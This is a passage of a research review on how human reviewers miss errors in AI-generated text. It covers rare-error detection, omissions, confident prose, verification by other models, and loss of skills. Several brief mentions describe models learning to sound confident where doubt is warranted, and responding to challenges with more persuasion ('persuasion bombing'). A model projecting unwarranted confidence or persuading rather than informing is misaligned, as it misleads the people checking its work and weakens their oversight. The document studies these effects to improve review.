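Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. When tools were rare, they also decided more quickly that an image contained none. Researchers have since found the same effect with mammograms, baggage scans and driving hazards, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show it too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

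Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a leading explanation of the effect in which two thresholds shift when targets are rare. People need more evidence before they call something a target, and they give up searching sooner.

Reviewers who give up sooner leave part of the image unexamined. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites eye-tracking research in which more than a third of the cancers that radiologists missed were in areas they had never looked at. A radiologist who missed a cancer this way could still honestly report that she had checked the scan.

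Demanding more evidence is a change in the response criterion from signal detection theory, and it can be sensible. If a reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and a missed error counts the same as a false alarm, her best criterion in the standard model is

criterion = ln[(1 − *p*) / *p*] ÷ sensitivity

where *p* is now the share of statements that are wrong. The table shows what follows for a reviewer with a sensitivity of 3, which is high.

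| Statements that are wrong | Best criterion | Errors missed | Right statements flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 1.53 | 51% | 0.1% |

Her ability to tell correct statements from wrong ones is the same in every row. If 10 of 1,000 statements are wrong, she makes about 6 mistakes with the criterion in the last row, most of them missed errors. With a criterion of 0, she would miss fewer than one error on average but raise 66 false alarms. The stricter criterion is better if all mistakes are equally bad, but much worse if a missed error could injure a patient. At an error rate of 1%, a criterion of 0 would be best only if a missed error were 99 times as bad as a false alarm.

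The effect may also depend on how rare each type of error is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, which could explain some of the gap. If the same holds for AI drafts, a reviewer who often finds wrong digits could still be poor at finding invented sources, because she almost never sees them.

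Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that many misses are hasty responses, which people can correct if given the chance. That would help document reviewers, who can usually go back. But in later experiments with realistic X-ray images of luggage, people still missed targets more often when they were rare, even with the chance to correct their answers. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses to wandering attention. In their experiment, 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays.

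Feedback is a bigger obstacle to applying these findings to AI review. In many of the experiments, people learned after each image whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, this feedback keeps confirming that "nothing there" was the right answer. Caruso and colleagues describe studies of road hazards and of abnormal blood cells in which people adopted a stricter criterion for rare targets only when they received feedback. This held for both novices and experts in the blood-cell study.

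Office reviewers rarely get such feedback. Someone who approves an AI-written memo may never learn whether it was right, so she might not become as strict as the people in the original experiment. She could still come to expect few errors because she finds few. The rise from 7% to 30% does not predict how many more errors she will miss when a model improves.

### Text that reads well

Good prose may also cause reviewers to miss errors in a language model's output, a problem that does not arise with a warning light or a category on a scale. Readers may take clear, confident text as a sign that the writer knew the subject. This is often a reasonable guess with human writers, because someone unsure of the facts may also write vaguely or awkwardly.

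Suppose a junior colleague's memo has 100 passages, 10 of them wrong. Half of the wrong passages read awkwardly, and so do a tenth of the right ones. A manager who rereads only the awkward passages rereads 14, including 5 of the 10 wrong ones. Now suppose a model writes a memo with the same number of passages and errors, but only 5% of the wrong passages and 5% of the right ones read awkwardly. The manager rereads 5 passages, which contain half an error on average. Awkwardness no longer helps her find errors, and she may take the shortage of awkward passages as evidence that the memo is good.

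In *Black Box Warning*, Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, for a plan to treat a patient with cryptococcal meningitis, a fungal infection around the brain that affects people with HIV. The model produced a detailed, well-organised plan with two dangerous recommendations. It advised starting HIV medicines within two weeks, although a randomised trial had found that early treatment increased deaths. It also relied mainly on drugs to lower the pressure inside the skull, when doctors need to drain spinal fluid. Both recommendations were as fluent and authoritative as the rest of the plan.

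Developers often have people rate a model's answers, then train the model to produce answers that score well. Schwartz and colleagues point out that raters prefer confident answers, so a model can learn to sound confident where a careful expert would express doubt.

The example shows that a model can write a dangerous error in convincing prose, but not that the prose would make a doctor miss it. Someone who does not know when to start HIV medicines would miss the error in a badly written plan too. To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers would have to give reviewers the same errors in polished and unpolished versions of the same text. Sánchez thinks it plausible that fluent language increases automation bias, but found no direct test of this among the clinical studies in his review. Good prose might even help a careful reviewer, since a clear claim is easier to compare with a source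 than a vague one.

### What carries over to language models

There is experimental evidence that wrong advice from a language model can mislead people who know that such models make mistakes. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which 44 doctors, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three cases. These doctors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial included no doctors who hadn't taken the course, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

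Any of the mechanisms above could explain this result. A doctor may have accepted the suggestion without checking it, anchored on it, overlooked a case detail that contradicted it, or found the wording persuasive. The findings on anchoring are probably the easiest to carry over from older systems, because doctors also follow wrong advice from human experts, and a chatbot's answer is a form of advice. The evidence on fluency is weaker because it consists of an argument and examples.

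The findings on attention and rare targets come mostly from images, and checking a text against a source involves a further step. Someone looking for a tool in a picture can recognise it once she looks at it properly. A proofreader can do the same with a misspelled word, and Wolfe and colleagues apply their account of rare targets directly to proofreading. But a wrong figure in a memo looks like any other figure. To recognise the error, even a reviewer who looks straight at it has to remember the figure, find the right place in the source and read it carefully enough to notice that the two differ.

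## Why some kinds of error are caught far less often than others

Even a careful comparison of a draft with its source can miss some errors. For example, a figure can match the source exactly and still be the wrong one to use. A check can find an error only if it includes the evidence that would reveal it.

### Four places to find the evidence

Suppose an AI summarises a company's climate report and a manager reviews the summary. The table sorts the errors it might contain by the evidence she would need to catch them.

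| Where the evidence is | Example | A check that reveals the error | A check that cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the text itself | "Emissions fell from 400 to 450 tonnes" | Reading the sentence attentively | Confirming that the report exists |
| In a source | The summary gives the 2019 figure for 2020 | Comparing the figure with the report's table | Rereading the summary |
| In a rule or background knowledge | The figure stands under 2020 in the table, but it covers only some sites and the manager needs the whole company | Applying the rule to the table and its footnotes | Finding the figure in the table |
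| In what is absent | The summary leaves out that the company changed its counting method in 2020, so the two years are not comparable | Reading the report, listing what a summary must contain, then looking for each item | Confirming every sentence of the summary |

Rule errors are hard to catch because an ordinary check seems to confirm the figure, so the manager has good reason to stop checking. An omission leaves her nothing to look up. A summary is also supposed to leave out most of its source, so she has to judge whether a missing fact mattered before she can call it an error.

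The same error can be easier for one reviewer to catch than for another. A pharmacist may see from the text alone that a dose is ten times too high, while someone else would have to look it up. Similar errors can also need different checks. A database search can reveal that a court case was invented, but not that a draft misdescribes a real one.

Many of the Americans whom Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they compare AI results with other online sources. This can expose a wrong date in an answer about history, but not an omission from a summary of an internal report that is not online.

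Cunningham's *LLM verification* (2025) sorts properties by how much work it takes to verify them. Checking that a program passes a particular test is easy, while checking that it does everything its specification requires is hard. People will be tempted to do the easy check and treat it as the hard one. But a program can pass every test its author thought of and still fail in a case she forgot. Similarly, a figure can appear in the cited table and still be the wrong figure.

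### The emissions experiment

Beck and colleagues compared detection of errors that a source reveals with detection of errors that only a rule reveals. Each of their 2,784 participants reviewed ten tables. The same three tables always came first, with suggested values that were either all right or all wrong. The other seven followed in random order, four with a wrong value and three with a right one. The researchers calculated each participant's overall performance from these seven.

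Between the slips, of which participants caught 82%, and the rule errors, of which they caught 31%, were values from the wrong place in the table, either another year or another "scope". Participants caught about 77% of these. (Scopes separate a company's direct emissions from those of the electricity it buys and those elsewhere in its supply chain.)

The errors may have been caught in this order because some wrong values were easier to mistake for correct ones when checked against the table. A participant who searched the table for a value with a wrong digit would not find it. A value from the wrong year would be there, so the participant also had to notice the column heading. A value that broke a rule could appear in the table under the correct heading.

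Participants did worse on the hardest tables than if they had simply guessed. They flagged 31% of the rule errors, whereas tossing a coin on every screen would have flagged half. A habit of accepting the suggestion when in doubt could explain that figure, but not the result for the table with a correct value that looked wrong, where 79% rejected the suggestion. On both tables, most people probably saw something that seemed to settle the question and reached the wrong answer.

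The 31% figure for rule errors should be read with caution because the experiment tested each error type on very few tables. Only seven of the ten tables could have contained an error under any given scoring of the results, and the researchers spread four types of error across them. They name two tables with unusually low accuracy, from BlackBerry and JetBlue. The BlackBerry table contained a correct value that looked wrong, so the 31% probably comes mostly or entirely from the JetBlue table. With this many participants, the experiment measures quite precisely how crowdworkers handle one or two difficult tables, but it is a poor guide to rule errors in general. An easier rule might have produced 60% and a harder one 10%. To estimate a rate for the whole type, researchers would need many more tables, even if fewer people reviewed each one.

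The AI was also simulated, and no group worked without its suggestions. Someone extracting the figures without AI might have picked the same wrong value from JetBlue's table. The experiment therefore shows that people often missed the error, but not that the AI's suggestion led them to miss it.

### Effort, pay and first impressions

The evidence is mixed on whether participants would have caught more errors by spending more time on the task. Time spent had almost no correlation with accuracy (below 0.04). But Beck and colleagues also ran a regression that divided participants into four groups by time and controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and the experimental conditions. In that analysis, people who took longer were more accurate and let fewer wrong values through, but they also rejected more correct values.

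These results can both be true. A few people who leave a page open while doing something else can hide a relationship in a simple correlation, but they matter less when participants are divided into four groups. Time also reflects difficulty, not just care. Excluding the two hardest tables, people were slightly less accurate on the tables that took them longer. Nobody assigned participants a pace, so neither analysis shows what would happen if an employer made its reviewers slow down. The slower participants may have caught more slips without catching any more rule errors.

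Half of the participants could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of a payment of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate tenth. The bonus had no clear effect, but this is weak evidence about incentives in general because the bonus was small and most people could not win it. Beck and colleagues also suggest that participants were already doing their best, and some had written to them that they were enthusiastic about the task. A reviewer who checks more because of a bonus can still miss errors if she does not know which emissions the rules include.

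The AI's accuracy on the first three tables made no meaningful difference either. Three tables may be too few to change anyone's opinion of an AI, and a participant who missed the early errors would have had no reason to become suspicious.

Participants' prior attitudes to AI and automation mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of them answered six questions on the subject. Those with a more favourable view accepted more of the wrong values and were less accurate overall, while sceptics rejected more values, both right and wrong. The difference in accuracy may partly reflect the experiment's unusual mix of values. Four of the seven scored values were wrong, so a person who rejected everything would have been right 57% of the time. In an office where one value in 50 is wrong, the same readiness to reject could make a sceptic less accurate than her colleagues.

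When people had to type in the correct value, they flagged fewer values, both wrong and correct ones, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Beck and colleagues mention only the extra missed errors in their abstract, which makes the requirement look harmful. In the results, however, people who had to supply corrections were slightly more accurate overall (68% compared with 66%), though accuracy did not differ in the regression. Whether the requirement does harm therefore depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

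### Noticing what is missing

The emissions experiment contained no omissions, but Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, compared omissions with other errors in a chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a language model writes before its answer. They showed each of 800 crowdworkers in the United States a single example, with a picture, a short description of a social situation, the model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable.

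The researchers took reasoning they had checked for errors and put an error into some of it in one of three ways. They removed a step that the verdict depended on and hid the gap, made one step contradict another, or added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported. They also paired each of the 400 situations with two verdicts, one matching the label in an existing dataset and one contradicting it. Participants then answered whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error. The table shows the share who said yes.

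| Reasoning | All verdicts | Verdict matched the label | Verdict did not match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error added | 15.5% | 4% | 27% |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 55% | 82% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 51% | 78% |

People noticed missing steps much less often than contradictions or invented details. Since everyone answered the same question, the 15.5% false-alarm rate can serve as the comparison for all three types. Sensitivity, calculated with the formula from signal detection theory, is about 0.7 for missing steps, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. These values describe the participants as a group, because each person gave only one answer.

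Contradictions and invented details were about equally easy to notice, even though the evidence that a detail is invented is outside the reasoning. The picture and description were on the same screen as the reasoning, so comparing them took little effort. A reviewer who has to request a file from another department would probably catch fewer invented details than these figures suggest.

The verdict had a large effect on which errors participants reported. When it did not match the label, 27% reported an error in reasoning that had none, perhaps because they treated their disagreement with the conclusion as a flaw in the argument. When the verdict matched, participants reported fewer errors of every kind, and 69% failed to report a missing step. Similarly, a manager reading a memo that recommends what she already wanted to do has little reason to recheck the argument and may not notice that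 part of it is missing.

Park and colleagues also varied how confident the reasoning sounded, using words such as "clearly" or "might". An error was reported by 47.0% of participants when the wording was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. This is some direct evidence that style affects scrutiny, although confidence is only one part of fluent writing. The percentages appear to include cases where the reasoning had no error, so confident wording may have reduced false alarms as well as correct detections.

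The researchers acknowledge that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating. A reader who sees no error in such reasoning is arguably right. A missing step in an argument also differs from a missing fact. A doctor can discover that a drafted message to a patient leaves out a test result by comparing the message with the record, while the participants had to work out what a complete argument would contain. The 39.4% should therefore not be taken as a detection rate for omissions in general.

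### Models find the same errors difficult

Something about the task itself probably makes omissions hard to notice. When Park and colleagues tested six models, the models detected 30% to 68% of missing steps, depending on the model, compared with 70% to 94% of contradictions and 50% to 88% of invented details. People may also miss errors because they are tired, bored or too trusting, but those causes alone would give little reason to expect models to have difficulty with the same types of error.

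Missing steps may be hard to detect partly because checkers don't know what to look for. In a further test that asked a general question about errors, 31% of missing steps were detected and 20% of sound reasoning was wrongly flagged. Adding definitions of the three error types raised detection of missing steps to 79% and left false alarms at 20%. Instructions to look specifically for a missing premise raised detection to 90%, but they also raised false alarms to 50% and reduced detection of other errors. Sensitivity to missing steps, which accounts for false alarms, was therefore higher with the definitions (about 1.6) than with the instructions to look for a missing premise (about 1.3). The human participants received only the general question, so it is unknown whether definitions would help people as much.

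Omissions also seem to be common in what models write. When GPT-5.2 labelled the errors in explanations written by the six models, including itself, omissions were the most frequent type, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations. That share is doubtful, because in a smaller test with the same kind of labelling, only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations had any error.

Models that review research papers also catch some types of error far more often than others. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two older models reviewed manuscripts with 145 known errors. The better one found about 70% of invalid statistical claims but only 20% to 36% of contradictory numbers, and neither found any reversed trends. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), one reviewing system found 35.4% of planted errors about experiments and 10.0% of those in reasoning. Some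 systems in that comparison give only their five to ten most important comments, so their scores may be lower than the share of errors they actually detect.

### When a better model changes the mix

In the invented example at the start, the share of errors caught fell when a better model made fewer slips. Suppose instead that the better model makes fewer errors of both types, with 4 slips and 10 rule errors in the same number of drafts. Reviewers still check everything and recognise 80% of slips and 30% of rule errors.

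| | Older model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Slips made | 40 | 4 |
| Rule errors made | 20 | 10 |
| Slips caught | 32 | 3.2 |
| Rule errors caught | 6 | 3 |
| Share of all errors caught | 63% (38 of 60) | 44% (6.2 of 14) |
| Errors left | 22 | 7.8 |

This is arithmetic with made-up numbers, not a finding. If *s* is the share of errors that are slips,

share caught = 0.8 × *s* + 0.3 × (1 − *s*)

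As slips disappear, the share of errors caught falls towards 30%, the rate for rule errors. A change in the mix of errors cannot push it below that, so a lower share would mean that reviewers were checking less or had become worse at checking, or that errors of the same type had become harder to recognise.

Readers of the drafts are still better off. The better model makes only 14 errors, so even if reviewers caught none, fewer would get through than the 22 that did before. But this assumes the number of drafts stays the same. If the office produces three times as many because they take so little effort to write, 23.4 errors get through. Also, seven of the 7.8 errors that get through in the original number of drafts are rule errors, which may do more harm than a wrong digit.

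### Are newer models' errors harder to see?

The calculation assumes that better systems get rid of slips faster than they get rid of rule errors. Machine translation offers a partial test. Around 2016, neural systems began to replace statistical ones, which had assembled translations from phrases in earlier texts. Castilho et al. (2017) had professional translators compare the two for four language pairs. The neural translations were more fluent and had fewer errors overall, but the results for omissions, additions and mistranslations were mixed. The improvement was therefore clearer in fluency, which a reader can judge from the translation alone, than in these three kinds of error, which she can find only by comparing the translation with the original.

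Yamada, in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators*, compared how well students corrected statistical and neural machine translations. In a 2014 experiment, 43 Japanese students had corrected a statistical translation of an English text about Steve Jobs. Yamada repeated it with 28 other students and a neural translation of the same text. The statistical translation contained 31 major errors and the neural one 10. Students corrected 77.7% of the errors in the statistical translation, leaving an average of 6.9, and 68% of those in the neural one, leaving an average of 3.2. As in the calculation, the students who worked on the neural translation corrected a smaller share of the errors but ended up with a better text.

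The errors that survived suggest why. In the original text, Apple's Gil Amelio "turned to" the company NeXT for an operating system, but in the neural translation he moved to NeXT. The sentence read naturally in Japanese, and most students overlooked the mistake, which accounted for 38% of all the errors left in their versions. Another sentence credited Jobs as executive producer of *Toy Story*, but in the translation he became a member of it. Students edited this sentence more than average but often introduced another mistake, such as saying that he had invested money. In terms of the interception formula, they recognised the error but failed at *c*, the correction.

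Both sentences had also been among the hardest in the older translation. The neural system removed many other errors but left the ones in these sentences, which is the kind of change in the mix of errors that the calculation describes. But the evidence is thin, because the experiments used one text and different students, and a single difficult error among ten can move the correction rate by up to ten percentage points. Yamada concludes that the difference in correction rates was not significant.

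The most systematic evidence comes from *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge one another's solutions. Nearly all the checking models caught a smaller share of the errors made by stronger models, on questions of knowledge and logic as well as mathematics. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from the weaker Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B.

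Checkers miss more of the wrong answers from stronger models, and the kinds of mistake in those answers explain this better than the difficulty of the problems. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface errors, which became rarer as models improved. A stronger model might overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake. Difficulty could have produced the same pattern if strong models failed only on hard problems, where any wrong answer would be difficult to spot. Zhou and colleagues guarded against this by comparing solutions to problems that every model had got wrong at least once. They also found no consistent link between a problem's difficulty and how often the checkers rejected wrong answers to it.

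This gives some support to Rowe's claim that better models leave well-formed errors behind, but it does not show that people find those errors harder to see. A checking model may accept a wrong solution because it would have made the same mistake, and shared mistakes could be more likely here because both Qwen models come from the same developer. The models are also well behind the best ones of 2026. To test whether people find these errors harder to see, researchers would have to give reviewers real errors from older and newer models, without saying which model made which error, and measure how often they caught each type.

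A better model's lower error rate before review is a poor measure of how much it improves the reviewed work. In one of Zhou and colleagues' comparisons, a larger model got 10.3 percentage points more of the mathematical problems right than a smaller one. After GPT-4o had filtered out the solutions it judged wrong, the difference was 2.5 points, because GPT-4o had caught more of the smaller model's errors. The effect is similar but smaller in the invented batch, where the better model makes 77% fewer errors but 65% fewer reach readers after review.

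## What a reviewer must know, and how that knowledge is misjudged or lost

Two reviewers can compare the same draft with the same source, and only one may notice the error, because she knows something the other does not. *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues, 2025) provides an example from a survey of students and staff at a German university campus. The survey asked them to plan a factory's output for the highest profit. The factory can make 100 units in total. Product A earns 50 per unit and product B earns 30, and output of B may not exceed output of A by more than 20 units. The best plan is 100 units of A and none of B, which earns 5,000. Many respondents chose 80 of A and 20 of B, which earns 4,600.

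Suppose an AI had proposed the 80–20 plan. A reviewer could confirm that it stays within 100 units, obeys the rule about B and earns 4,600 as stated, and approve it. To reject it, she has to realise that a plan can obey every rule without being the best. She also needs a way to test whether a better plan exists, such as swapping one unit of B for one of A and seeing that profit rises by 20.

A factory manager may know both products thoroughly and never think of the swap. A mathematician would think of it at once, but might not know that the factory's customers only buy A and B together, which would make the "best" plan useless. A reviewer can therefore know the subject without knowing how to check, or the reverse. Both kinds of knowledge raise *d*, the share of checked errors that she recognises, but only for the errors they cover. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists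 in the mammography experiment chose the right category more often than their colleagues did, but still less than half the time.

A reviewer also needs to know where her knowledge ends. This does not help her see the error, but if she realises that she cannot judge the plan, she can pass it to someone who can. If she instead reports that she has checked it, her colleagues may see no reason to check it themselves.

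### Confidence without a test of competence

The factory problem came from the last of three surveys conducted over about six months. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, compared all three. Between the first and last surveys, the share of respondents who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The table shows how many respondents said they could check whether a solution was correct.

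| Type of problem | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100% | 94.3% | 86.4% |
| Difficult | 85.7% | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Complex | 65.0% | 72.7% | 59.1% |

In the third survey, respondents also reported using AI most for difficult problems. Hümmer and colleagues conclude that people may be handing over harder work while losing confidence that they can check it.

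The samples are too small to support much of this. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 respondents, all volunteers from one campus. Some people left between surveys and others joined, so part of any change may come from different people answering. The 68.1% is 15 of 22 people. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 84%. Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests and describe their results as exploratory.

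A bigger problem is that respondents only reported whether they could check anything, and nobody tested them on it. The researchers did record how many solved four mathematical problems, but solving a problem is a different task from finding a mistake in someone else's solution.

They then compared these results with what ChatGPT users believed. On the factory problem, 93.8% of those who had used ChatGPT thought its answer was correct, while 47.8% of all respondents answered correctly. The second figure includes people who worked without ChatGPT, and the users may have done better or worse than they did, so the difference does not measure overconfidence.

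The size of the gap is also uncertain. Huemmer and colleagues give the share of correct answers to the factory problem as 47.8% in one table and 13.0% in another, and their headline gap of 80.8 percentage points relies on the lower figure. The later paper's abstract gives the gap as 34.6 points, but subtracting 47.8% from 93.8% gives 46. The figures for proving an answer correct are inconsistent too. Only one person used ChatGPT on the easiest problem (what is 20% of 150?), yet 90.9% of ChatGPT users supposedly said they could prove the answer. One person cannot produce that percentage, so it must include people who had not used ChatGPT.

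This study does not establish that people overrate their ability to check AI output, though they may well do so. If respondents had overrated themselves at the start, the fall in confidence could even mean that they came to judge themselves more accurately. Hümmer and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people look for deliberate errors in AI solutions. Researchers could then compare the number of errors each person finds with the person's own prediction.

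### Sixteen researchers checking their own work

Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched people check AI output instead of asking them whether they could. Sixteen academic researchers each spent half an hour using a chatbot for a task they had already planned, such as finding literature or summarising a paper, and thought aloud as they worked. They did not know that the study was about checking.

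Eleven were doctoral students and five were postdoctoral researchers, so most knew how academics assess a source. But many were still new to their topic, since ten had worked on it for a year or less. The table lists some of the checks they made and where each one can fail.

| Check | What it can reveal | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the chatbot for its sources | Documents to open | The chatbot may invent them |
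| Looking up a reference in Google Scholar | Whether the publication exists | A real paper may not support the claim |
| Looking up the author or journal | Whether the source is reputable | A reputable source can still be irrelevant |
| Searching a paper for a phrase from the answer | Where the paper discusses the point | The chatbot may have reworded it |
| Asking a second chatbot | Whether the two agree | Both may make the same mistake |
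| Recalculating an example with other software | Whether the numbers are right | The formula may be the wrong one to use |

One researcher asked a chatbot for sources three times and kept getting the same two links, along with invented references in a convincing academic format. Another searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then searched for "mind perception" and found the passage. Someone who stopped after the first search might have concluded that the chatbot had made the idea up.

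People who settled a doubt mostly did so by leaving the chatbot and checking the original source. This was slow, partly because cited papers often had relevant-looking titles but did not support the claim. One researcher trusted a tool's label that a paper was a systematic review, although he distrusted the chatbot built on that tool. The label was wrong, and he discarded the paper because of it.

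Knowing the subject mainly helped people decide when to start checking. A researcher who knew a paper's list of deceptive practices noticed that the chatbot had merged two items. Newcomers often had nothing to compare an answer with. One said of an unfamiliar term, "I have never heard of this. So this is, I guess, useful." But others became more careful when they did not know a topic.

People could also misjudge how much they had checked. One researcher doubted a quotation, found it in the paper and accepted the next two without looking. Several put off checking until they wrote up their results. Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that people new to research may never reach that point.

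These observations show how checks succeed or fail, but not how often. Nobody counted the errors in the chatbots' answers, so a detection rate can't be calculated. People who think aloud also report only the decisions they are aware of making, so the observations miss sentences that a researcher accepts without thinking about it.

### Twenty minutes of research on an unfamiliar subject

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, did know which answers were wrong. They gave 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI, and gave a final estimate.

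GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Those who were given only its answers spent about 16 hours each on research and were then right on 74% of the questions, about as many as if they had accepted every answer without checking.

The research helped participants somewhat in telling right answers from wrong ones, because their confidence rose more when GPT-4 was right. But on average it also rose when GPT-4 was wrong. Many participants explained that they had come to believe the answer because they found nothing to contradict it.

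How much a fruitless search should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely she was to find the error. If the AI is right 75% of the time, then

chance that the answer is right = 0.75 × (1 − *f*) ÷ [0.75 × (1 − *f*) + 0.25 × (1 − *d*)]

where *d* is her chance of finding evidence against a wrong answer and *f* her chance of finding apparent evidence against a right one. Suppose *f* is 5%. For an expert with a *d* of 0.9, finding nothing raises the chance that the answer is right from 75% to 97%. For a newcomer with a *d* of 0.3, it raises it only to 80%. Both have searched and found nothing, and the newcomer will feel as reassured as the expert unless she knows how poor her search was.

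Even the newcomer can reasonably become somewhat more confident, and sometimes she will do so when the answer is wrong. But if she weighs the evidence correctly, her *average* confidence in wrong answers should fall. In the example, her confidence rises to 80% in the 70% of cases where she finds nothing and drops to 33% in the 30% where she finds the contradiction, for an average of 66%. Since the participants' average rose, they probably read too much into finding nothing, or into finding support for some part of the answer.

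Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The study does not show that GPT-4's answer caused it, because every group that did the research saw that answer first. People who start from their own guess may also grow more confident in it as they read. GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, so a few unusually misleading ones could have had a large effect.

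Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. They did no better than the other participants, getting 73% right. Experts later reviewed the questions for the 12 wrong answers and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Someone who knew the law of evidence could have picked out the useful questions, but the participants needed help because they did not know the subject.

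### When a team looks better at checking than it is

People working with an AI can be more accurate than either would be alone, even if they are not good at finding its errors. Recchia and colleagues suggest that this happened in an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who could talk to a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they did not.

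Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time, both on those questions and on the rest. If she uses her own answers where she knows them and accepts the model's answers elsewhere, she gets 30% + 70% × 0.75 = 82.5% right. She beats the model by 7.5 percentage points, although she catches none of its errors on the questions she could not answer herself. Her advantage disappears if the model improves until it correctly answers every question she can.

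A company could easily misread such a result. A trial on routine questions would show that its staff improve the AI's results, and managers might then rely on the same staff for questions that no one on the staff can answer.

### Asking the model to defend its answer

A reviewer who is unsure of an answer can ask the model to explain it, and object if the explanation seems weak. This takes much less effort than finding a source, but it can leave her more confident without giving her much new evidence. In one version of this problem, called "persuasion bombing", consultants challenged a model's output and the model responded with more persuasion.

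A justification helps only if convincing ones come more often with right answers than with wrong ones:

odds after = odds before × (share of right answers with a convincing justification ÷ share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose again that the model is right 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. The reviewer assumes that it can produce a convincing justification for 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. After reading a convincing justification, she puts the odds that the answer is right at 9 to 1, or 90%. But if the model can do so for 85% of its wrong answers, the odds are only about 3.2 to 1, or 76%.

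Further questions make this worse. If she challenges the model three times, gets three convincing replies and treats each as separate evidence, she will be about 99% sure. She should be at most 78% sure, and less if the replies merely restate one another. Replies that make a wrong answer sound right will mislead anyone who lacks the knowledge to spot the error, even if they aren't meant to persuade.

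These numbers are invented, and real evidence on questioning a model is limited. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed 399 conversations about factual questions from the Bowman experiment. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they reached the right answer and 5.6 when they reached the wrong one. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern, but conversations about long stories did not. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, which would produce this pattern even if asking did no harm.

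In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people discussed difficult two-option questions with GPT-3.5, an older model. The model alone answered 75% of the questions correctly, while people who discussed them with it answered 69% correctly. Either people rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones, or the model was less accurate in conversation. People who also read arguments the model had written for *both* options got 73% right, which was not clearly different from the model alone. The experiment therefore gives no sign that discussion helped people find errors, but also no direct evidence that they were misled by the model's arguments.

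Questions are more useful when the answer points to something the reviewer can check elsewhere. In the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, a chatbot gave a researcher the page number of a quotation, so she could look it up. Another researcher asked a chatbot why it had called an example a deductive inference. The reply did not make things clearer, and the researcher went back to a paper already known to be reliable.

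### Losing the skill to AI

Reviewers may also lose knowledge they once had. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to stay competent to oversee an AI, but the AI now does the work that gave them that practice. Its hypothetical example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who might eventually stop noticing a strategic omission. The article is an opinion piece and offers no new data on this.

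Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, brings together several studies, mostly of people who were still learning. In a randomised experiment, high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this. In another experiment, management consultants did data-science tasks better with GPT-4, but afterwards knew no more than colleagues who had used ordinary online resources. In a preprint, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a similar loss of learning in programming.

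For employers, these experiments suggest a risk that new staff will not learn skills, but they provide little evidence about whether experienced staff lose skills they already have. The students who used the chatbot ended up worse off than those without it, while the consultants ended up level with their comparison group and had done better work in the meantime.

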